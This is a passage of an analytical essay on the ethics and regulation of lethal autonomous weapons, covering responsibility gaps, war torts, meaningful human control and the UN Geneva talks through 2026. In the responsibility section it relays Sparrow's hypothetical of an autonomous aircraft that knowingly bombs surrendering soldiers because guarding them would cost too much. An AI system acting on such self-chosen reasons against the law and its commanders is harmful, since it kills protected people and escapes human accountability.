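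Sparrow answers that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and concludes that launching one expresses disrespect even if the robot is only a tool. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty, but admits that it makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

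It also makes the case less permanent than Guersenzvaig needs. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, as they have to missiles, the convention could change, and using the weapons would no longer be disrespectful. Guersenzvaig cannot easily avoid this by saying that the machine does the killing, because the weapons he discusses have no minds and are much closer to Sparrow's tools than to agents. Anyone who refuses the machine in the invented example also has to explain to 30 more families why respect required leaving the decision to a human who made a mistake.

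### The choice not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky oppose autonomous weapons even assuming the machines follow the law better than soldiers do. They start from the fact that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never oblige them to. They retell George Orwell's story, made famous by the philosopher Michael Walzer, of an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it, because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

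Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows, against every legitimate target, all the time. Heller and others reply to arguments from compassion that soldiers' anger and cruelty must count as well, so Shany and Shereshevsky do not base their case on compassion alone. They stress that a human can always decide to hold back, for whatever reason, and that the people under attack can hope for this. They consider that possibility part of human dignity.

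The invented example leaves this argument out because its error rates count only non-combatants. Orwell's man was a combatant, so sparing him would not improve anyone's score for discrimination. Arkin's own evidence suggests that such restraint may once have been common. He cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War in which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, replacing soldiers with machines could greatly increase lawful killing.

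Orwell could see that the soldier he spared was holding up his trousers. A howitzer crew firing at a distant trench cannot see the men in it, and cannot spare anyone once the shell has been fired. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore strongest against replacing infantry, and weaker where the autonomous weapon would replace artillery. They also concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection, and that a machine programmed to hold back as people sometimes do would weaken it, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They therefore support a strong presumption against the weapons rather than an absolute prohibition.

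### Who answers for a machine's crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a different argument that does not depend on how often machines go wrong. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The enemy's relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no targeting error and knows that they are surrendering. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge:

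- **The programmer** may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its makers can no longer predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** accepted a risk by launching the weapon, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice.
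- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that we would take seriously. If it could, it would be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrong and no one can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow compares it to the use of child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to deserve punishment. An army could close the gap by decreeing that the commander is always to blame, but Sparrow thinks this would only move the injustice from the victims to the commander.

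The argument works best for machines with reasons of their own, like the aircraft in the story. Sparrow conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the argument relies on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some weapons then in development probably had no agency and merely transmitted their users' intentions. The weapons Guersenzvaig discusses are of this simpler kind. His later remark about whom to blame if a robot vacuum cleaner killed someone suggests that he expects a human to be responsible for what such a machine does.

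Even simple machines raise a narrower legal problem. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that an autonomous weapon could do things that would be crimes if done with intent, but the weapon cannot have intent and its commander may have had none either. Heller replies that accountability gaps are overstated and that soldiers and machines do not differ significantly in this respect. He has a point about mistakes, because a soldier who kills a civilian through an honest error has usually committed no war crime. In the invented example, the criminal courts might convict nobody for the soldiers' 50 deaths or for the machine's 20. A commander who knowingly sends an unsuitable weapon into a crowded town is easier to blame, and Arkin's responsibility advisor would at least record who accepted the risk. But the advisor could not give that person control over what the machine did next,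 which is why many states see human control as a remedy.

### War torts and the responsibility of states

On accountability, Guersenzvaig cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who proposed "war torts" in a 2016 article. A tort is a wrong for which a court can make the wrongdoer pay, without convicting anyone of a crime. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons create a need for a similar category in war, much as modern tort law arose when the machines of the Industrial Revolution began injuring people in large numbers. A war tort would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which the state is responsible. Guersenzvaig calls this a promising avenue for discussion but does not develop it, citing lack of space.

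The proposal avoids the problem of intent by moving liability from the individual to the state. Critics can reply that states already answer for what their armed forces do. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI may make individual responsibility hard to establish, and turns to state responsibility instead. According to an essay on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), state responsibility does not require intent, and governments that are not content with it could make negligence a crime under international law, much as many countries criminalize negligent homicide.

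Negligence liability would cover a commander who ignored a known defect, but not one who took all reasonable care. A war tort might not cover that second case either, because Crootof's definition requires a serious violation of the law. Governments would have to decide whether a careful attack becomes such a violation when the machine selects the wrong person. If they decided that it did, the victim's family would have a claim without proving anyone's guilt. This would meet part of Sparrow's demand, because the state would have to acknowledge the death and could be made to explain it, though perhaps no individual would ever answer for it. A treaty creating war torts would also have to set up a tribunal or claims commission, because courts in one country generally refuse to hear suits against another country over the conduct of its armed forces in war.

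## Human control and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons now include some form of human control. Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control, which means that people know enough about an attack, and have enough time and authority, to judge it and answer for it. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what would count as control.

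Article 36 started from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding what the target is. That person is in the loop but contributes no judgement. Later in 2013, Article 36 set out what it expected of the people in charge of an attack:

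- They must have enough information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target and the likely effects of the weapon.
- One of them must take a positive step to start the attack.
- They must be accountable for the outcome.

This standard also covers some weapons that are not autonomous. An officer who must approve 90 strikes in an hour has 40 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to check the evidence. Such weapons would fall outside Guersenzvaig's definition because a human approves every attack, but the officer's control would not be very meaningful.

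Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also relies on the idea of meaningful human control to deal with the responsibility gap. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with such control. This is plausible for individuals, but states could still be liable without it.

### One rule for every weapon, or several

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the kind of human control required should differ between weapons. They propose strict control as the default, with looser control only for exceptions that states list in an international agreement. Even under an exception, humans must bear criminal responsibility for what the weapon does, make the moral decisions about people's lives and property,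 and be able to keep the weapon from attacking indiscriminately.

The difference matters for a weapon like the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. If the radar detects a missile six kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds before it hits. Requiring a person to approve each target for every weapon could therefore get the crew killed. But if the rule for all weapons were loosened to suit the Phalanx, so that a person only had to watch and be able to stop the weapon, an army could also send a drone to hunt people in a city while an operator watched.

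Under the graded rule, states could list missile defence at sea as an exception, since a missile has nobody aboard. If the crew used the same gun against small boats, the default would apply again and a person would have to approve each target, because a boat might belong to a fisherman.

The graded rule gives the better result in both situations. Like Guersenzvaig's precautionary approach, it also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. Its disadvantage is that states have to agree on the exceptions, and navies that already depend on such guns would be unlikely to accept the default until that was done.

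### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful because people disagree about what it requires. In a 2019 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, which had published Guersenzvaig's article a year earlier, she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Before an army could use an autonomous weapon, people would have to test rigorously how well it performs compared with humans. Cummings doubts that keeping a human in control always makes a weapon safer, since people are slow and make mistakes under pressure.

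Certification would supply the evidence that Guersenzvaig found missing in 2018. But it is not obviously less vague, because somebody has to decide which error rate is acceptable and under what conditions to measure it. A certificate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the enemy stops wearing uniforms, or the fighting moves from open country into a town, a commander has to decide whether the results still hold, and that decision is a form of human control. Cummings is right that human control over an untested weapon is worth little, because people cannot control a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict. Her proposal therefore works better as an addition to human control than as a replacement for it.

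### Whether human control would satisfy Guersenzvaig

In his 2018 article, Guersenzvaig rejects giving a machine the authority to start using lethal force unsupervised. This implies that a human should supervise, but he does not say how closely. He is not known to have endorsed meaningful human control by name.

If control means that a person must approve each target, then no weapon used in this way is autonomous by Guersenzvaig's definition. The requirement would amount to a ban on using autonomous weapons and would achieve nearly everything he argues for. A ban on possession would differ only in that it would also forbid armies to keep weapons that could attack without approval after only a change in a software setting.

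Human control can mean that a person watches the weapon and can stop it. The attack is then supervised, but Guersenzvaig's worry about telling civilians from combatants remains wherever the person has too little time to notice a mistake. Control can also mean only that a person sets the area, duration and kind of target in advance. That would allow the unsupervised attacks he objects to, although tight limits could protect civilians, for example by confining the weapon to an empty desert. Whether he should accept a control requirement instead of a ban depends on the kind of control required, which governments have spent years arguing about in Geneva.

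### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a particular type of weapon. One of them, from 1995, banned blinding lasers before they were in wide use. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would like to repeat that success. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

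The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but the principles are not binding and do not ban any weapons.

Many governments came to support a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then produced a draft and revised it after each round of talks.

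The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines autonomous weapons much as Guersenzvaig does, by their ability to find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The draft adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human sets the parameters of its targets, which rules out the argument that a person who sets the conditions is always in the loop.

The first tier prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, and any use of a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The second tier calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should have a human assess the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its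 mission without human intervention, and make sure it can be switched off in time or disable itself.

The verb "should" makes the second tier much weaker than the first. An earlier draft, from November 2024, prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 that prohibition was gone, and states only "should" ensure control. "Context-appropriate" resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded rule but lacks their strict default and agreed list of exceptions, so each state can largely decide how much control is appropriate.

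The draft never describes human control as "meaningful". The UN's disarmament office lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group finished its work at a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The states reached consensus partly by removing or softening what some of them disliked.

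One paragraph had said that states shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil said they regretted. The deletion was a serious loss for anyone who wants a preemptive ban, because rules about use apply only once an army has the weapon.

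The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to put "human" before both nouns, presumably so that control by software would not count. In a United Nations transcript, Greece also prefers the earlier wording but accepts the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

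The definition changed in a way that matters for Schmitt and Thurnher's example of a tank formation in the desert. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguishes a class of targets, within which the weapon makes its own choice, from a specific group that the attack's planners have identified, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a weapon that chooses within a class but seems to exclude one sent against a particular formation, even if the weapon decides which tank to hit. If so, states have excluded the example that caused Guersenzvaig the most trouble, but have also left some weapons he would call autonomous outside the rules.

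States reached consensus on the wording of the control paragraph but disagree on whether it adds anything to the law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in late 2025 the chair moved the paragraph from the part of the draft on existing obligations to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

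### Who wants a treaty

The Red Cross wants a treaty that goes further than the draft. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the July version a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposes two additions:

- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people
- a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships

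The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, including by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. It supports the rule about objects with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A weapon that learned to treat the bus as a target might strike it after it had returned to civilian use. Earlier versions of the draft contained a rule of this kind, but the July version did not.

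Stop Killer Robots first demanded a preemptive ban and now says it wants new international law to ensure human control over force. Human Rights Watch, one of its members, also wants to prohibit systems that target people, but was willing to leave this for the negotiations. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 likewise considers the lack of this prohibition a critical issue, though one unlikely to be resolved soon.

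Russia opposes new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law applies fully and that the weapons could reduce harm in war, an argument similar to Arkin's. He called human control important but said that each state should decide on its form, which would let a state claim to satisfy the requirement whatever it did.

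The United States also considers existing law sufficient. Its military policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

China's position is harder to classify. At the September meeting, it supported developing rules by consensus within the convention. But in 2022 it had proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to stop once activated and evolving by themselves beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such weapons, so this ban would not cover most of the weapons that worry Guersenzvaig.

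Austria, Brazil and Pakistan are among the states pressing for a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that support a binding instrument in general and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Of those 76, 70 are parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members. The 26 countries that spoke most in March 2026 were more evenly divided: 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

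### How the draft compares with Guersenzvaig's proposal

The December 2025 draft addresses several of Guersenzvaig's concerns without adopting the ban or moratorium he asked for.

| Guersenzvaig in 2018 | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot discriminate are illegal and impermissible | Prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law |
| Offensive weapons will roam in search of targets | States should limit the area, duration and types of target |
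| Those who want the weapons must show that they are safe enough | States should review the weapons' legality and test them, including in realistic simulations |
| No machine should start using lethal force unsupervised | States should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| Governments should ban the whole class, or at least suspend its use | No general ban and no moratorium |

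The closest match is the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons. Guersenzvaig and Wood disagree about how many autonomous weapons that prohibition covers, and the draft does not resolve the disagreement.

Guersenzvaig's evidence supports the Red Cross's proposal better than it supports the general ban he wants. The proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, where his doubts that machines can tell who is a legitimate target are strongest. It would allow some that attack tanks or missiles, which machines recognise fairly well. It would not fully meet his objection to unsupervised killing, because an attack on a tank can also kill the people inside.

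### The votes in New York and the 2026 Review Conference

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has supported work on autonomous weapons by large majorities. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution on them by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, with 8 abstentions. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions. In 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and both Russia and the United States voted against. The number in favour rose to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and some governments that vote for them have not said they want a treaty.

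A majority was not enough for a decision at the talks in Geneva. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026 to decide what should follow the group's work. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

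Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, marking it as still in dispute. On Friday night, the planned protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

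Løvold supports a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. His headline blames both the United States and Russia, but he reports only Russia's objections from the final hours. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to both countries and confirms that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for developing regulations, but any party can still block what the talks produce.

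States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks had failed to produce a ban on either. Russia has called discussing autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. It could not veto a treaty negotiated there, but it could refuse to join, as it, China and the United States did with the mine ban. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, though it might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere.
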